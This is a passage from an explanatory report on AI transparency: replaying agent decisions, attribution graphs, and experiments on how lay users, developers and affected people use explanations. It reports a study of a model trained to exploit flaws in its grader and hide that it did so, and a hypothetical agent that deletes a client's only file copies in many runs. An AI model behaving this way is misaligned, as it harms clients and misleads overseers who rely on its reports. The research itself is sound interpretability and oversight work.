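| "Only copies" added, second possible result | 38 of 100 | The stated reason mattered little, or the agent disregarded the new sentence |

With 100 runs of each version, the difference between two such rates would typically vary by six or seven percentage points through chance alone. A drop of 30 points is therefore clear evidence of an effect, but a drop of two points could be due to chance.

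Investigators already have real incidents to study. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions recent cases where AI systems did not behave as intended, including one during AISI's own testing.

Investigators can also compare a replay with the model's answers to direct questions. Suppose they ask the model behind the invented company's agent, in a separate conversation, whether deleting a client's only copies would be harmful, and it answers yes. A developer who relied on that answer would expect the added sentence to restrain the agent. If the agent still deletes the files in 38 of 100 runs, the answer was a poor guide to its behaviour, much as Haiku's correct account of addition was a poor guide to how it adds.

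If an engineer testing a credit formula changes the number of missed payments, the formula has to use the new number. The replay is less reliable because it changes a fact through a sentence in the prompt, which the model may process as an invented detail of a test. The replay would then fail to test the effect of the fact itself. Investigators can reduce this doubt by conveying the fact in several ways, such as through a document the agent finds for itself, and checking that the result holds.

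### Who can use which evidence

| | Developers | Regulators and incident investigators | Users and affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A mechanism they may be able to alter | Expert evidence on one disputed mechanism | Very little without an interpreter |
| Written reasoning | Early warning across many runs | A record from before the action, possibly incomplete | An argument they can check for errors |
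| Replay | A test of a suspected cause, and later of the repair | Evidence of whether a given fact mattered | A counterfactual for their own case, if the company runs it |

Developers gain most from the graphs, because they have the weights and can change the model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Asking the model about its aims did not reveal them. But an internal feature linked to the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, and in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem, one sign of the trained behaviour, from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers knew what kind of aim they were looking for,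 whereas a developer looking for a real hidden fault would not.

Outsiders can also use the technique if a model's weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, reports that several groups have reimplemented the technique and that a free software library supports small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Outside evaluators of the leading closed models depend on whatever access the developer grants.

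A replay suits regulators better than a graph. They can choose which fact to change, understand the result as a difference between two rates and have someone else repeat the test. They will seldom be able to judge a graph themselves, and a method that succeeds on a quarter of prompts is a poor basis for a general duty to supply one. A replay requires the developer or deployer to have kept the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools it could use and the data it was given. Investigators cannot reconstruct these from the written reasoning alone, so a duty to keep them would be more useful than a duty to make the model explain itself.

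The value of a model's written reasoning depends on what the user wants to know. If she only wants to know whether an answer is right, she can check the steps, and it hardly matters if the model reached the answer another way. To learn why a system treated her as it did, she needs the real cause. For example, the invented lender might replace its formula with a language model, which refuses the applicant and gives her missed payments as the reason. She could ask the lender to run her application 20 times as it stands and 20 times with one missed payment instead of two. If the model refuses her 19 times in the first set and four times in the second, the stated reason was correct. If it refuses her 19 times in both, correcting the clerk's error will not get her the loan, and she has good reason to ask what else was in her file.

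## Experiments on whether people can use what they are told

If a lender reran the applicant's file 40 times and sent her the results, she would still have to understand them and act on them. Researchers have tested how people use such information by showing them explanations and recording what they say and do. The studies measure at least four outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

An explanation might make the woman who scored 585 trust the lender more. It might also help her understand the score well enough to predict what it would be with one fewer missed payment, detect the payment that a clerk entered twice, or successfully challenge the refusal and get the loan. A polite but empty letter could raise her trust without helping her do any of these other things.

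The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it.

### Lay users and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a weighted sum like the invented lender's formula. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

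The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four presentations and 250 with no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments were included to test whether participants would notice the formula's mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom apartment with three.

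People who saw the short, two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so the disclosure improved their understanding. But it did not help them use the model. On the ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it. Those who saw the two-feature formula departed from the prediction as much as those whose eight-feature formula was hidden, even though they had reported being more confident in the model by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

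Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screens. Their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were also further from the real price than those of people who could not see the weights. People with no model did better on that apartment than any group that had one.

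A second experiment with 750 people used prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused participants. The results were much the same, except that the difference in stated confidence was no longer significant.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and could revise them afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

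weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to predictions from the short visible formula and the long hidden one. However, people who saw the formula's coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at the apartments.

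The last experiment tested that idea by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably overloaded people with information. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output.

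The participants who could not see the weights still had some functional transparency, because they saw the inputs, the predictions and the model's errors on the practice apartments. The experiments therefore measured what technical transparency added. Seeing the weights helped people anticipate the model's predictions but could make them worse at catching its errors. The participants had no stake in the apartments, though, while a refused applicant has more reason to look closely and knows her own payment history.

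### Developers and explanation tools

Developers can also misread technical information, although they should be better placed to use it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) examined how data scientists use explanation tools. According to the summary in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), charts from tools such as LIME and SHAP often gave data scientists a false sense of security, and they over-trusted and misused the tools. This is a serious problem for a lender whose staff use such charts to check a credit model.

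Other specialists say they have little faith in these tools. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed people who work on AI transparency within their organisations. Of the 19 who answered a question about explanation methods, 12 distrusted the results outright and the other seven were sceptical or unsure. These findings need not conflict, because the Mozilla respondents were a small group with unusual experience of transparency work, and a person can express doubts in a questionnaire and still accept a persuasive chart at work.

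Some people interviewed for the Mozilla report had noticed that experts in fields such as medicine often do not admit when they cannot follow an explanation, so the developers never learn that it failed.

### Affected people and an explained court ruling

In November 2026, University College Dublin publicised an experiment by its business school and Trinity College Dublin on how people react to court rulings. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

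Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. They also made people less inclined to appeal:

| Explanation | Average intention to appeal, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers see explanations as a way to strengthen the perceived legitimacy of the courts. They found that people's trust in the process increased mainly because they felt it was fair, and that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

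Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on who gives up. Suppose that courts make 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong:

| Invented case | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| An explanation that helps people judge their own case | 80 | 360 | 440 |

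Both explanations reduce the total number of appeals by about a quarter, so measuring the average intention to appeal cannot distinguish between them. The reassuring explanation leaves 15 more wrong rulings unchallenged, while the informative one exposes 20 more and spares 180 people a pointless appeal.

In the Dublin results, a description of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for an explanation of the particular recommendation. Most of the effect therefore occurred without case-specific reasons, which is concerning. People might reasonably object less once they know that a court's software is sound, but they cannot learn from a general description whether it made a mistake about them. Courts also learn from appeals. Loomis lost his, but it led to the warnings that Wisconsin judges now have to read.

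Other studies find that explanations and fair treatment improve people's opinion of a decision. In *Rejected by an AI?*, 921 people rated a rejected job application. An explanation raised the perceived fairness of an AI's rejection from 1.86 to 2.18, the same rating as a human's unexplained rejection. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people thought AI judges were less fair than human judges, but that a hearing and a more interpretable ruling narrowed the gap.

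Evidence from real courts is consistent with this, though it doesn't involve AI. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports that defendants in Dutch criminal cases who felt fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. This correlation does not prove that the treatment caused the difference.

### Explanations without information

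If explanations raise trust largely by making people feel respected, an explanation that tells people nothing might raise it too. For example, the letter to the refused applicant could read, "Our system carefully considered all the relevant information in your application." D&B told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain data, which was not much more informative.

The Dublin experiment cannot show how well such a letter would work, because it compared giving people an explanation with giving them none. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of being given any explanation at all, researchers would need another group whose explanation was just as long and courteous but had no content. They could also plant an error in some of the cases. If the empty explanation raised trust as much as the real one, and neither helped people find the error, courts would have little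 reason to welcome the extra trust.

Some evidence suggests that trust and understanding do not always go together. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) asked participants in a pilot to rate explained decisions. Those who thought the procedure fair also tended to trust the decision-maker, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between rating the procedure as fair and finding the explanation understandable was only 0.23, too weak for the pilot to distinguish from chance. Participants who knew more about AI rated the decisions as fairer and more trustworthy. Citing research of this kind, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky warn that organisations can nudge people into trusting AI simply by giving them a lot of information.

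Experiments can also make people more discerning than they would normally be, by letting them compare explanations. A refused applicant normally gets only one letter. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) describes two online studies of how explanation styles affect people's sense of justice. The researchers suspected that people would judge an explanation differently if they could compare it with others, so they tested people's judgments both with and without a comparison.

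### Explanations in conversation

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed text or display. An applicant who can question a chatbot might notice more, because she can ask about what she doesn't understand and skip the rest. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that systems that adapt through interaction with the user contribute most to understanding but were the least used.

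Recent research suggests that the design of a conversation with AI affects how much people learn from it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another from that year in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn. It also cites a 2026 study in which AI advice designed to improve both decisions and learning improved learning less consistently. None of these studies tested whether people could contest a decision, but they give reason to doubt that a helpful chat always leaves people better informed.

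A chatbot can also make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. If the applicant asks what her score would be with one missed payment, a chatbot that runs the lender's formula will correctly reply 625. One that only composes a plausible answer may be as wrong about the credit model as Haiku was about its own addition. To test such a chatbot, researchers would have to compare its answers with the model's results as well as ask applicants whether they found it helpful.

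Researchers can also judge explanations by the decisions people make with them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did this for parole decisions and found that explanations about fairness made them fairer. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating of trust, but it concerns only the people making the decisions. A prisoner refused parole would still need a way to challenge the refusal.

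### What the experiments have measured

The experiments described so far cover the four outcomes very unevenly:

| Outcome | Technical transparency | Functional transparency | Causal transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Little effect from visible weights; a clear rise from a description of how a court's AI worked | No separate test | A clear rise from reasons for a court's AI recommendation |
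| Understanding | Better predictions of a short formula | No separate test | Mostly people's own ratings |
| Detection of errors | Worse with visible weights, unless a note pointed out unusual cases or people estimated first | No separate test | Over-trust among data scientists using explanation tools |
| Successful challenge | Only the intention to appeal | No test | Only the intention to appeal |

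The middle column, functional transparency, has the fewest entries, although regulators and hospitals rely on that level most. In the apartment experiments, everyone with a model saw its errors during practice, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of that information. They could measure it by giving the model's error rate to only some participants.

The bottom row matters most to affected people. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the British justice system, found no study of how AI affected the people in whose cases it was used. Evaluators had mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.

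A lender could fill part of this gap using real cases. It could randomly send refused applicants either its usual letter or one with exact points and a counterfactual, then count how many in each group reported a mistake and had the refusal reversed. It would also need to check a sample of files for mistakes, since a low count might mean either that there were few or that the letters had not helped applicants find them.

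### What people say they need

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy, between October 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of disclosure, such as sources, confidence indicators and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered them.

The researchers measured unmet needs by converting the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who said the item was available. Users gave an average rating of 82, and on average 47 per cent of them said an item was available, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 22 points for policymakers and 17 for builders. Among users, 28 per cent thought current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders.

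These gaps partly reflect differences in awareness, since only 32 per cent of users had heard of model cards, compared with 76 per cent of builders. The calculation also leaves out people who answered "I don't know". For independent audits, 121 of the 400 gave that answer.

All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy. Builders were more likely than users to want to understand how a system works, while users were keener on sources they could check. Users' wishes also depended on the task. The share who chose a statement of the tool's limits as one of the three most useful disclosures rose from 12 per cent for an everyday question to 44 per cent for a question about health. Users' largest unmet need, with a gap of 55 points, was an indication of how confident the system was in its answer.

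These preferences fit the apartment experiments fairly well. A full list of weights, which appeals more to builders, made errors harder to catch. A note that a particular apartment was unusual removed that disadvantage, and it resembles the warnings about limits and low confidence that users want. But a confidence figure might not work as well. It comes from the same system as the answer, so people may trust it too much, as data scientists did with explanation charts.

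People refused a loan or investigated for fraud are a different audience from chatbot users. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), earlier studies show that affected people judge automated decisions by whether they can contest them and whether they feel reduced to a data point. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports that a legitimate way to contest a decision makes the process seem fairer, and that people prefer that a new decision-maker hear the appeal. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) adds that affected people need to know what a system is for and which values guided its use.

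Very little of this seems to reach affected people. Mozilla's researchers surveyed 52 builders, only 19 of whom finished all the questions, and interviewed another seven. When they asked what builders provided to affected people, they received only one answer, that such people generally cannot debug a system. That answer assumes explanations are for debugging, which is how a developer would use them. A loan applicant whose file contains a clerk's mistake wants it removed and has no interest in debugging the lender's formula.

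The builders did not follow their own recommendations for business customers either. They often used model cards but ranked them last among the disclosures they would recommend. They ranked dashboards highly, yet none of their organisations offered one.

### One body of evidence, several views

Organisations could keep one set of evidence and present it differently to each of these audiences. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Shapley values. An ordinary user might see only a ranking of the most important features, while an engineer sees the values for every case.

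Zhu and colleagues develop the idea into a design for AI systems. Each explanation links to a particular version of the evidence, includes a list of its simplifications and preserves any disagreements. If the evidence changes, someone must review every explanation that depends on it.

The invented lender's shared record would contain its formula, the applicant's file and the repayment results. The applicant would get a letter about her missed payments, the regulator would get error rates by age, and the engineers would get the weights. Once the clerk's error was found, correcting the file would change her score to 625 and mark the old letter as wrong. At present, the lender might correct the file and never tell her that she should have been given the loan.

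Links to common evidence would also let readers find accounts that do not match, as METR did when it read Anthropic's private risk report. The survey by Smith and colleagues offers some support for the approach, because the three groups wanted broadly similar things and differed mainly in how well they thought existing disclosures served them.

The approach requires someone to keep all the versions up to date, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a single account may be enough where audiences have similar needs. Privacy and trade secrets will sometimes prevent people from following the links to the evidence. The approach is also untested, as its two example applications are hypothetical.

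A more serious danger is that people will treat the shared record as the authoritative account. If the lender chooses what goes into it, the lender's letters, reports and engineering charts can all agree and still mislead. Outside investigators therefore need their own evidence, as ProPublica had for COMPAS. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial scrutiny may require independent accounts.

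It also matters who designs the views. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, argue that technical staff should take most of the responsibility because they know the available methods and can apply them at the lowest cost. But existing disclosures suit builders best. Technical staff can build the views, but the people who will receive them should help decide what they include, and someone should test whether those people can use the result. Lucic and colleagues propose testing both whether explanations help people perform a task and whether they affect trust.

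Some people will lack the time or knowledge to use even a well-designed explanation. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest that representatives who share their interests could examine the details for them, just as car buyers leave safety tests to regulators. A refused applicant could take her letter to a consumer adviser, who would check it against the lender's record. The adviser would need access to the formula and the file, and enough independence from the lender to tell her if the letter was wrong.
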